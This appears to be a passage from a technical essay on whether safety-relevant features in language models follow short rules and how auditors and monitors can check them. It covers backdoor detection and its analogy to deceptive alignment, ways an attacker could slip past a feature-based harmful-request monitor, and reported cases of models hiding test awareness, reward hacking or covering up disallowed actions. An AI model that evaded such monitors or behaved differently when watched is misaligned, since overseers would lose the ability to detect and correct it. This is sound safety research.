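Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, describe absorption as one reason that features miss texts they should respond to. They gave a language model examples of text that activate a feature, had it write ten similar texts, and checked how often the feature was active on them. In a dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 82 of 1,347 easily interpretable features missed at least half of the new texts, and 23 missed at least 80%. Flaws in the new texts do not explain the misses, because human judges rated 79% of a sample of missed texts indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for texts that had activated the feature.

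These figures cover only features that are fairly common and respond to short snippets, which excludes about four-fifths of a dictionary this size. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, so adding features doesn't solve the problem. If an upstream feature misses half of its cases, a rule that relies on it needs other inputs to cover the missed half.

### Missing features and error terms

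A missing feature can make a rule look simpler than it is. Suppose a later feature is the XOR of independent features *a* and *b*, and the dictionary has no entry for *b*. If *b* is on 10% of the time, the later feature matches *a* 90% of the time and looks like a noisy copy of it. If *b* is on half the time, *a* does not help predict the later feature, even though switching *a* by hand changes that feature on every prompt.

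The information about *b* is in the *error term*, the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to rebuild. Experimenters often leave this error in place when they change a feature, so that the rest of the model still receives it. The truth table they measure then holds only for that prompt's error. For example, if the dictionary lacks "fiction", one of the three inputs to the harmful-request rule, experimenters can only switch the other two on and off. On a plain prompt, they would find that the output is the AND of those two inputs, while in a story they would find that it never turns on. If they delete the error instead, they may also delete the information about fiction, and the exception for stories would disappear from their results.

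### Features that are not switches

Some concepts don't fit a single on/off direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle. They call a feature with several dimensions *irreducible* if no rotation or shift separates it into parts that are independent or never active together. An SAE with only two entries for the circle would need both active at almost every point, which training penalises, so it tends to learn many entries for one feature.

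Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. In terms of on/off features, "the answer is Wednesday" is an OR of seven ANDs, each joining a starting day to the shift that leads from it to Wednesday. That makes 14 inputs. On a circle, if the starting day is at angle $\alpha$ and the shift is an angle $\beta$, the horizontal position of the answer is

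$$\cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$

and a similar formula gives the vertical position. This takes four inputs. Both versions have degree 2, because only one starting day and one shift are on at a time, so the OR is a sum of seven products.

Thresholding also discards positions between the days. Engels and colleagues found that Mistral's circle represents time continuously, which seven on/off features can't do.

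### Many transcoder features are single neurons

In October 2026, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* compared the features of 13 published transcoders with the neurons of the models they imitate. It counts a transcoder feature as a *neuron feature* if the directions it reads and writes both closely match those of one neuron. In late layers of Gemma models, neuron features made up 6% of transcoder features for the smallest model (1 billion parameters) and 37% for the largest (27 billion). Because neuron features fire often, they accounted for 58% of all feature activations for the smallest model and 83% for the largest.

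Most of the non-neuron features seem to depend on the training run. When the researchers trained two transcoders of a million features each that differed only in their random starting weights, about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other, and nearly half of those were neuron features. The non-neuron features also did little to reproduce how the MLP responds to small changes in its input. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, they scored about 0.05, while the whole transcoder and the neuron features alone each scored about 0.3.

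Where training starts can affect almost all the features in a transcoder's dictionary. With normal training, 11% of features read a direction resembling some neuron's. When training started from the neurons' own directions, 92% did, and the transcoder reached the same training loss. Two dictionaries with the same training loss can therefore give different lists of inputs for the same later feature.

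Researchers can read the rules for some late-layer features from the weights of one of the model's own neurons. But neurons aren't the right inputs for every purpose. Across 1,500 two-word phrases, the transcoder feature chosen to detect a phrase was active on it 76% of the time, while individual neurons almost never were. The researchers are unsure whether the model itself represents such phrases as features.

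Treating neurons as on or off also requires a threshold. The researchers kept roughly the 50 strongest neurons at each token. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when judged by their strongest activations, but harder when judged across their full range. A high threshold therefore makes a neuron's concept clearer, but it discards weaker activations that later layers may use and that the researchers suspect are often interpretable too.

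### Do models represent XORs of arbitrary features?

If models compute XORs by default, a rule of degree 2 could look like degree 1 almost anywhere. Marks tested this in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024). He put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of true and false statements about cities, half of which contained "not". Linear probes on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model detected almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, although the model has no obvious use for that combination.

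Marks found this surprising because the number of possible XORs grows exponentially with the number of features, and because linear probes should transfer very badly if XORs are as prominent as ordinary features. Suppose we train a probe to detect *a* on texts where *b* is always off. The XOR of *a* and *b* then equals *a* on every training example, so the probe should rely on both equally. On texts where *b* is on, the two disagree, so the probe should do no better than chance, but real probes often do much better.

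Attempts to reproduce the result had mixed success. One commenter combined the Alice/Bob label with the sentiment of Amazon reviews in another model and reached at most 75% accuracy. That accuracy isn't evidence of an XOR, because OR matches XOR in three of the four cases. Another commenter found that probes on Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, beat 75% only at the last layer and at one stage of training. Some of Marks's probes for other labels scored well below 50%, which he traced to a small dataset whose training and test halves weren't independent. A larger dataset fixed the problem.

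The XOR may be a by-product of other computation. If the model represents *a* slightly differently whenever *b* is on, a probe can detect the difference even if the model doesn't use it. Training seems to matter, because the XOR probe didn't exceed 75% accuracy after Marks shuffled the Llama model's weights. The XOR was also much less prominent than its inputs. "Not" and "Alice" showed up in the first and third main directions of variation in the activations, while their XOR showed up only from about the sixth.

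Newgas's toy network for computing ANDs suggests why probes could still transfer. A linear probe can also read XOR from the network's neurons, but solving for the weights from Newgas's simplified truth table gives weights about twice as large for XOR as for a single input. Training usually penalises large weights, so a probe would rely mostly on the single input.

XOR needed degree 2 in Lee and Kondor's later tests, but these tests don't settle the dispute. In one, classifiers had to detect mismatches, defined as complying with a harmful prompt or refusing a harmless one, which is the XOR of "risky prompt" and "refusal". Given only a score for each of these two, a linear classifier had an AUROC of 0.906 and a quadratic one 0.976. But neither classifier was given the activations, where the model might have stored the XOR in a separate direction. In another test, on Pythia models, the classifiers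 predicted whether a subject and a verb agreed in number. The subject and verb came from different sentences, so the model could not have computed whether they agreed.

### Can a flexible enough mapping fit any rule?

With nonlinear readouts, even a wrong rule can fit perfectly. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies *causal abstraction*, in which a researcher proposes a simple algorithm and looks for its variables inside a network. She first trains an *alignment map*, an invertible function that translates activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. She then runs the network on one input, replaces a variable with its value from another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

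Sutter and colleagues prove that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task can pass this test on any network that solves the task. They assume that different inputs always produce different activations, that every layer can produce every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables. Since the activations identify the input, the map can work like a lookup table. It can assign each input the value the algorithm requires and translate the altered coordinates back into activations that lead to the predicted output.

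The experiments went further than the theorem by fitting maps to networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used the same kind of sentence about Mary and John as the study that sorted links into ANDs, ORs and sums. The proposed algorithm has one on/off variable, which records the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, Pythia models with random weights passed the test every time. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. A linear map fitted almost perfectly only once the model was fully trained.

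One reply is that the theorem proves that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data. The maps generalised to new sentences with familiar names but did badly on names that were absent from the training sentences, so a held-out test that uses only familiar names isn't enough.

Another reply is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when there is reason to believe the relevant features are linear, but say they can't justify the restriction formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task.

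Lee and Kondor partly justify restricting the map. They prove that if a family of readouts has a limited number of adjustable weights and stays the same under every linear change of coordinates and shift, it must consist of all polynomials up to some degree. This rules out lookup tables but doesn't determine which degree to allow. They require the family to stay the same under these changes because, they argue, two models with identical outputs must have activations related by such a change, but they prove this only for the last layer.

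SAEs are far less flexible than an eight-layer map, but a large dictionary gives researchers some of the same freedom. A dictionary of a million features contains about 500 billion pairs. If the AND of each pair matched a prompt's label as often as a coin flip would, about 470 pairs would match all the labels in a set of 30 prompts by chance. Real features are active less than half the time and are correlated with each other, so the actual number could be very different.

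### Testing a claim of simplicity

Someone who claims that a deception feature depends on three earlier features should choose the rule using one set of prompts and test it with interventions on a second set. The second set should differ from the first in ways that matter, as the new names did for Sutter and colleagues. For deception, it could involve a different kind of lie.

Correlations are a poor substitute for interventions. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) switched off single features in four combinations of model and SAE, leaving the error term in place. When this changed the probability of the model's answer, predictions from the model's gradients got the direction right 91 to 97% of the time, but predictions from linear probes did so only 17 to 35% of the time. The probes probably failed partly because they read only the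 last token and so predicted no change for features inactive there.

Guo and colleagues also prove a more general limit. If an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary on natural prompts, observations alone are compatible with an effect of any size. They measured effects on the model's answer, but one could use the same method with a later feature as the output.

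Researchers should also repeat the count with dictionaries of different sizes and kinds, with different random starting weights, and with the model's own neurons. If a feature has three inputs in one dictionary and eighty in another, the count depends on the dictionary as well as the model. A rule would be much better evidence if it kept its low degree and still predicted the effects of interventions across several dictionaries, even if the names of the inputs changed.

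Random baselines show how much of an apparent rule comes from the search. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a version for probes. Researchers also train the probe on a control task, then subtract its accuracy on that task from its accuracy on the real one. For Boolean rules, they could run the same search on random labels and on a model with random weights. If the search finds equally short rules there, the original rule is weak evidence.

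Anthony (2026) proves in *Almost every Boolean function has central threshold degree* that when the number of inputs is large, almost every Boolean function has a threshold degree of half that number, rounded up or down. A random function of 40 inputs is therefore very unlikely to be a linear threshold function, which has threshold degree at most 1. But with three inputs, 104 of the 256 possible functions are linear threshold functions. Trained networks also favour simple functions in general, so ordinary features from the same layer that are on about as often would be a fairer comparison for a deception feature than random functions.

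## What would each answer mean for an audit?

If a safety-relevant feature depends on ten earlier features, an auditor can check what it does for every combination of them. If it depends on hundreds but follows a short rule, she can check the rule piece by piece, and the main danger is that she has missed a piece. If no short rule exists, she can only test the feature on samples of text, or read it directly without knowing what produces it.

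### Checking every row

Suppose the harmful-request feature has ten inputs and the auditor has already found them. Finding them is quick with interventions but can be impossibly slow without. The truth table has 1,024 rows. She sets the inputs to each combination, records whether the feature turns on, and compares the result with what a monitor should do. In the invented rule, the row for dangerous requests framed as fiction is wrong. To find out whether real text can produce that combination of features, she can have a language model write prompts until one does.

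One run per row isn't enough, because features outside the ten may occasionally change the result. If a row gives the same answer on 300 different prompts, she can be 95% confident that exceptions occur on fewer than 1% of similar prompts. Doing this for the whole table takes 307,200 runs.

Most rows almost never occur in ordinary text. If each input is on for one token in 1,000, independently of the others, three or more are on together about once in eight million tokens. The 56 rows with at most two inputs on therefore cover nearly all ordinary text. Tests on such text would rarely reach the other 968 rows, but an attacker can deliberately try to trigger them.

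Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022) describe a general form of this audit in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They compare a model with a reference model that people already trust, and look for the input on which the two differ most. If both models are decision trees, it is enough to compare pairs of leaves that the same input can reach. For a tree with 1,024 leaves and a reference with 8, that is at most 8,192 comparisons. Wei and colleagues treat a large difference as a reason to investigate, not as proof of danger, since the new model may have learned something useful.

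A standard worry about explanations that researchers fit to a model afterwards is that the explanation and the model can disagree, so an unusual input may look harmless according to the explanation and still do damage. A truth table over dictionary features is such an explanation, so the auditor should confirm any important row with real prompts in the unmodified model.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

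*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measured how much shorter a proof about a model can get when researchers understand the model. The researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLPs, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models attend about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the next smaller one, and copy whatever they attend to.

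The brute-force proof runs a model on all 16.8 million sequences. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention averages the tokens it copies. For the sequence 12, 40, 57, 30, this proof only needs to check sequences that contain 57, end in 30 and use at most one of the other two numbers. If the model gets all of those right, it must get the original right too. Even shorter proofs avoid checking all combinations of three numbers and put worst-case limits on whatever they skip.

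| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | $2^{30}$ |
| Sequences with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Best of the shorter proofs | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| A cruder version of the shorter proofs | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% | $2^{13}$ |

The last column counts the numbers still needed to describe the model's behaviour, given the structure the proof assumes the model has. Brute force assumes no structure, so it needs all 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million sequences. In general, proofs that left more structure unexplained took more computation.

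The guarantees get weaker because a proof must cover the worst case for anything it doesn't explain. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately and bounded the total error by assuming the small errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error. The same could happen with a feature that has three strong inputs and a thousand weak ones. A proof must cover the case where all thousand weak inputs push in the wrong direction at once, so it may guarantee nothing even though the three strong inputs nearly always determine the outcome.

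*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) turns this trade-off into a test for explanations from any source. It measures accuracy by how tight the guarantee is and simplicity by how little compute the proof takes. A complete table does badly on simplicity. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) criticizes earlier work for listing a small network's output for every input, because such a list compresses nothing and becomes infeasible for larger inputs.

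Gross and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how one could, in principle, derive a proof from a *crosscoder*, which is an SAE that rebuilds the activations of several layers from a single set of features. The proof goes through the model layer by layer. If the error before layer $l$ is at most $\varepsilon_{l-1}$, the error after it is at most

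$$K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + t_l,$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and $t_l$ is the error from predicting the layer's output with crosscoder features. If every layer could double an error, 24 layers could multiply it by 16.8 million. For whole models, the guarantees are still empty.

Part of $t_l$ comes from features that interact at the same neuron. This part would shrink if a single feature supplied most of each neuron's input. In a standard crosscoder for a 33-million-parameter model that writes short stories, the strongest feature supplied 30% on average. Adding a penalty during training raised this to 60%, and the crosscoder still reconstructed activations almost as accurately. Keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron and token preserved up to 63% of the full crosscoder's performance in the middle layer with a penalty, but only 10%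 without one. Researchers can therefore train a dictionary to give neurons fewer important inputs, at least in small models.

### A long list with a short rule

If the "dangerous substance" feature is an OR of 200 upstream features, one for each substance, its truth table has about $10^{60}$ rows. But an auditor can turn on the 200 inputs one at a time and check that each activates the feature on its own. If she suspects that some inputs cancel each other, testing every pair takes another 19,900 runs. A ten-input rule with no pattern needs 1,024 checks, about five times as many as the OR's 200 single-input checks, so a short description matters more than a small number of inputs.

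The auditor's list of inputs may lack a substance that the model's rule includes. She can detect this on ordinary text, because at least one of the feature's inputs should be on whenever the feature is on. If at least one listed input is on in each of 300 randomly chosen activations, she can be 95% confident that unknown inputs account for fewer than 1% of all the feature's activations.

It is harder for an auditor to notice that the model has no upstream feature for some substance. The safety feature then stays off and there is no activation to explain, so she needs a list of dangerous substances from outside the model. A sample of harmful requests can help indicate how long that list should be. If 8 of 1,000 requests each involve a substance that occurs nowhere else in the sample, the standard Good-Turing estimate is that about 0.8% of similar future requests will involve a substance not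 in the sample, though attackers may deliberately look for such substances.

A weighted vote of 5,000 features also has a short description, and the method of Wei and colleagues can find its worst case. Each input adds its own amount to the total, so one can minimize the total by choosing each input separately. Suppose the harmful-request feature has a threshold of 4, "dangerous substance" adds 3, "asks for instructions" adds 2, and 2,500 weak features each subtract 0.001. Turning on all the weak features would subtract 2.5 and turn off the harmful-request feature. But if no text turns on more than 300 features at once, the weak features can subtract at most 0.3, and the harmful-request feature stays on.

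The worst case therefore depends on which combinations the auditor considers possible. Wei and colleagues want to include every input the model could meet, however unlikely. For data with many dimensions, where most combinations are unrealistic, they suggest including only inputs within some distance of real examples.

### Backdoors and learnability

If the rule is complicated, the auditor has to rely on samples. After 3,000 random prompts without an error, she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1% on similar prompts. Such a test gives little protection against a *backdoor*, a change that makes a model behave differently on inputs with a secret trigger.

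Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) analyse when a defender can catch a backdoor in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. In their game, an attacker chooses a function from a known class, such as all functions of at most ten inputs, and then receives a random input as the trigger. The attacker must find another function in the class that gives a different output on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must decide which pair it was given.

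To test a suspicious input, the defender can run the possibly altered function on a random sample of inputs, train a new function on the results, and check whether the two functions agree on the suspicious input. Altered outputs are rare, so most samples contain none, and the new function tends to behave like the original. It therefore tends to disagree with the altered function on the trigger. Repeating the test with fresh samples and taking a majority vote makes the answer more reliable.

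With unlimited computing time, the defender's chance of failure is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$ times the class's *VC dimension*, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. The VC dimension can't exceed the number of bits needed to pick one function out of the class. With 16,000 candidate features, this limit is about 1,140 for functions of ten inputs and about 1,550 for ORs of up to 200. For arbitrary functions of 200 inputs, the VC dimension is more than $10^{60}$. If the backdoor changed one input in a million, the constants in the proof sketch by Christiano and colleagues imply that a defender would be right about 98% of the time for the ten-input functions and for the ORs. She could do little better than guess for arbitrary functions of 200 inputs.

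This defence can take exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues show that a fast learning algorithm for a class always gives a fast defence. They also prove that when programs can consult a random function, some classes have a fast defence but no fast learning algorithm.

One defence for decision trees, which involves no learning, counts how many input bits the tree reads before it reaches an answer and raises an alarm if the number is unusually large. If the bits are fair coin flips, a tree with 1,000 leaves reads 20 or more of them at most 0.1% of the time. A change to the tree that affects extremely few inputs has to involve a long path, so an input that triggers the change usually sets off the alarm. An auditor who knew a feature's decision tree could flag prompts with unusually long paths, though she would need a different cutoff if the earlier features it reads are rare and correlated.

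But checking each step of a rule separately can miss a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues describe a formula, found by Thomas Read, that is on when the last two inputs are on or when every input except the last is on. It differs from a plain AND of the last two inputs on only one combination, which acts as the trigger. The formula can be written as a chain of ANDs and ORs in which every gate receives each combination of its two inputs at least an eighth of the time, so no gate receives an unusual input on the trigger. Rewriting the formula exposes the exception. If a model computes a feature through a chain of short rules, the auditor may therefore also need the combined rule in terms of the earliest inputs. Detection also has a general limit, because cryptographic constructions can hide a backdoor so well that no efficient defender can find it.

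Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates when there are signs that it is in training and stops when those signs are missing. They note that the analogy is flawed because the trigger in their game is random, while a deceptive model's trigger would arise from its training. Training a new model in a similar way could therefore reproduce the deception. They are more hopeful about defences that examine how a function computes its answer, such as their defence for decision trees, but they have few examples.

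*Interactions between crosscoder features* reports a small experiment on a version of the story-writing model with a backdoor that makes it repeat a hateful phrase after a trigger word. Features interacted more strongly on the trigger, and on one token of the phrase, than on most other tokens. The crosscoder's training data contained no examples of the backdoor.

### When a correct rule doesn't help

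A truth table over earlier features describes when the harmful-request feature turns on, but not how later layers use it. The auditor could have a rule that perfectly predicts when the feature turns on, even if the feature hardly affects the model's behaviour.

Some single features have a large effect on behaviour. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Goel, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two answer choices. It answered all 129 correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48% when the prompt suggested that the user would do harm with the answer. The researchers traced this to a refusal feature that interacts with harm-detecting features and draws attention away from the correct answer. Pushing that one feature down raised accuracy to 93%. However, they found the feature by working backwards from the behaviour, and an auditor who starts from a feature's label can't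 be sure that the feature affects behaviour. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether steering it will change behaviour, so it makes sense to check those connections before tracing the feature's inputs.

Further training may also change the rule. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. If the same is true of dictionary features, the inputs to an audited rule would keep their meaning. The auditor would still have to rerun the table after each round of training, but could do so without starting the search again. Shone and Dunlap also tested "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, and most seemed to hide it instead. After such training, a feature might stay off on a dangerous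 topic even though the model could still be made to reveal the hazardous information.

Short rules may be easier to evade. Someone who knows the invented rule only has to keep one of two features off or turn "fiction" on. The designer can add checks for those rows of the truth table, but an attacker can then look for wording that an upstream feature misses, such as a nickname for the substance. Barez and colleagues list both malicious exploitation and false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of interpretability. I think false confidence is the bigger problem here, because a table with one missing input looks as complete as a correct one.

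### Reading the feature directly

A monitor can use a feature even if nobody knows how it is computed from earlier features, and this already works for some purposes. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model is cheating to get a high score. The neurons that Shone and Dunlap selected, without training on labelled examples, detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers.

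Researchers can also translate activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, this method revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The training rewards accurate rebuilding whether or not the description is true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

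Reading a feature directly takes little compute, and it stays useful even if the feature has thousands of inputs. But it doesn't show in advance when the feature will wrongly stay off. Tests reveal such failures only for the kinds of harm they include, whereas an auditor can use a truth table to find a combination of inputs that nobody has thought of testing. The two approaches work well together. The monitor reads the feature on every prompt, and the auditor uses whatever she knows about the feature's inputs to choose which prompts to test and which extra features the monitor should read.

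### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards more direct methods. Its main aim used to be to fully understand how models work, by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team now focuses more on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

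One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes the need for monitors that read activations more urgent. Anthropic already runs some based on translating activations into text, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the primary defence. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

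These decisions reflect what the teams expect to be useful soon, so they are only weak evidence about whether safety-relevant features have short rules. A truth table for one monitored feature is also a much smaller project than a full account of a model. Some of the new work still depends on upstream explanations. Lindsey mentions investigations of models that attacked real systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions, where the investigators want to know what led to a particular decision. They need only the inputs that mattered to that decision, which can be few even when the complete rule is very long.
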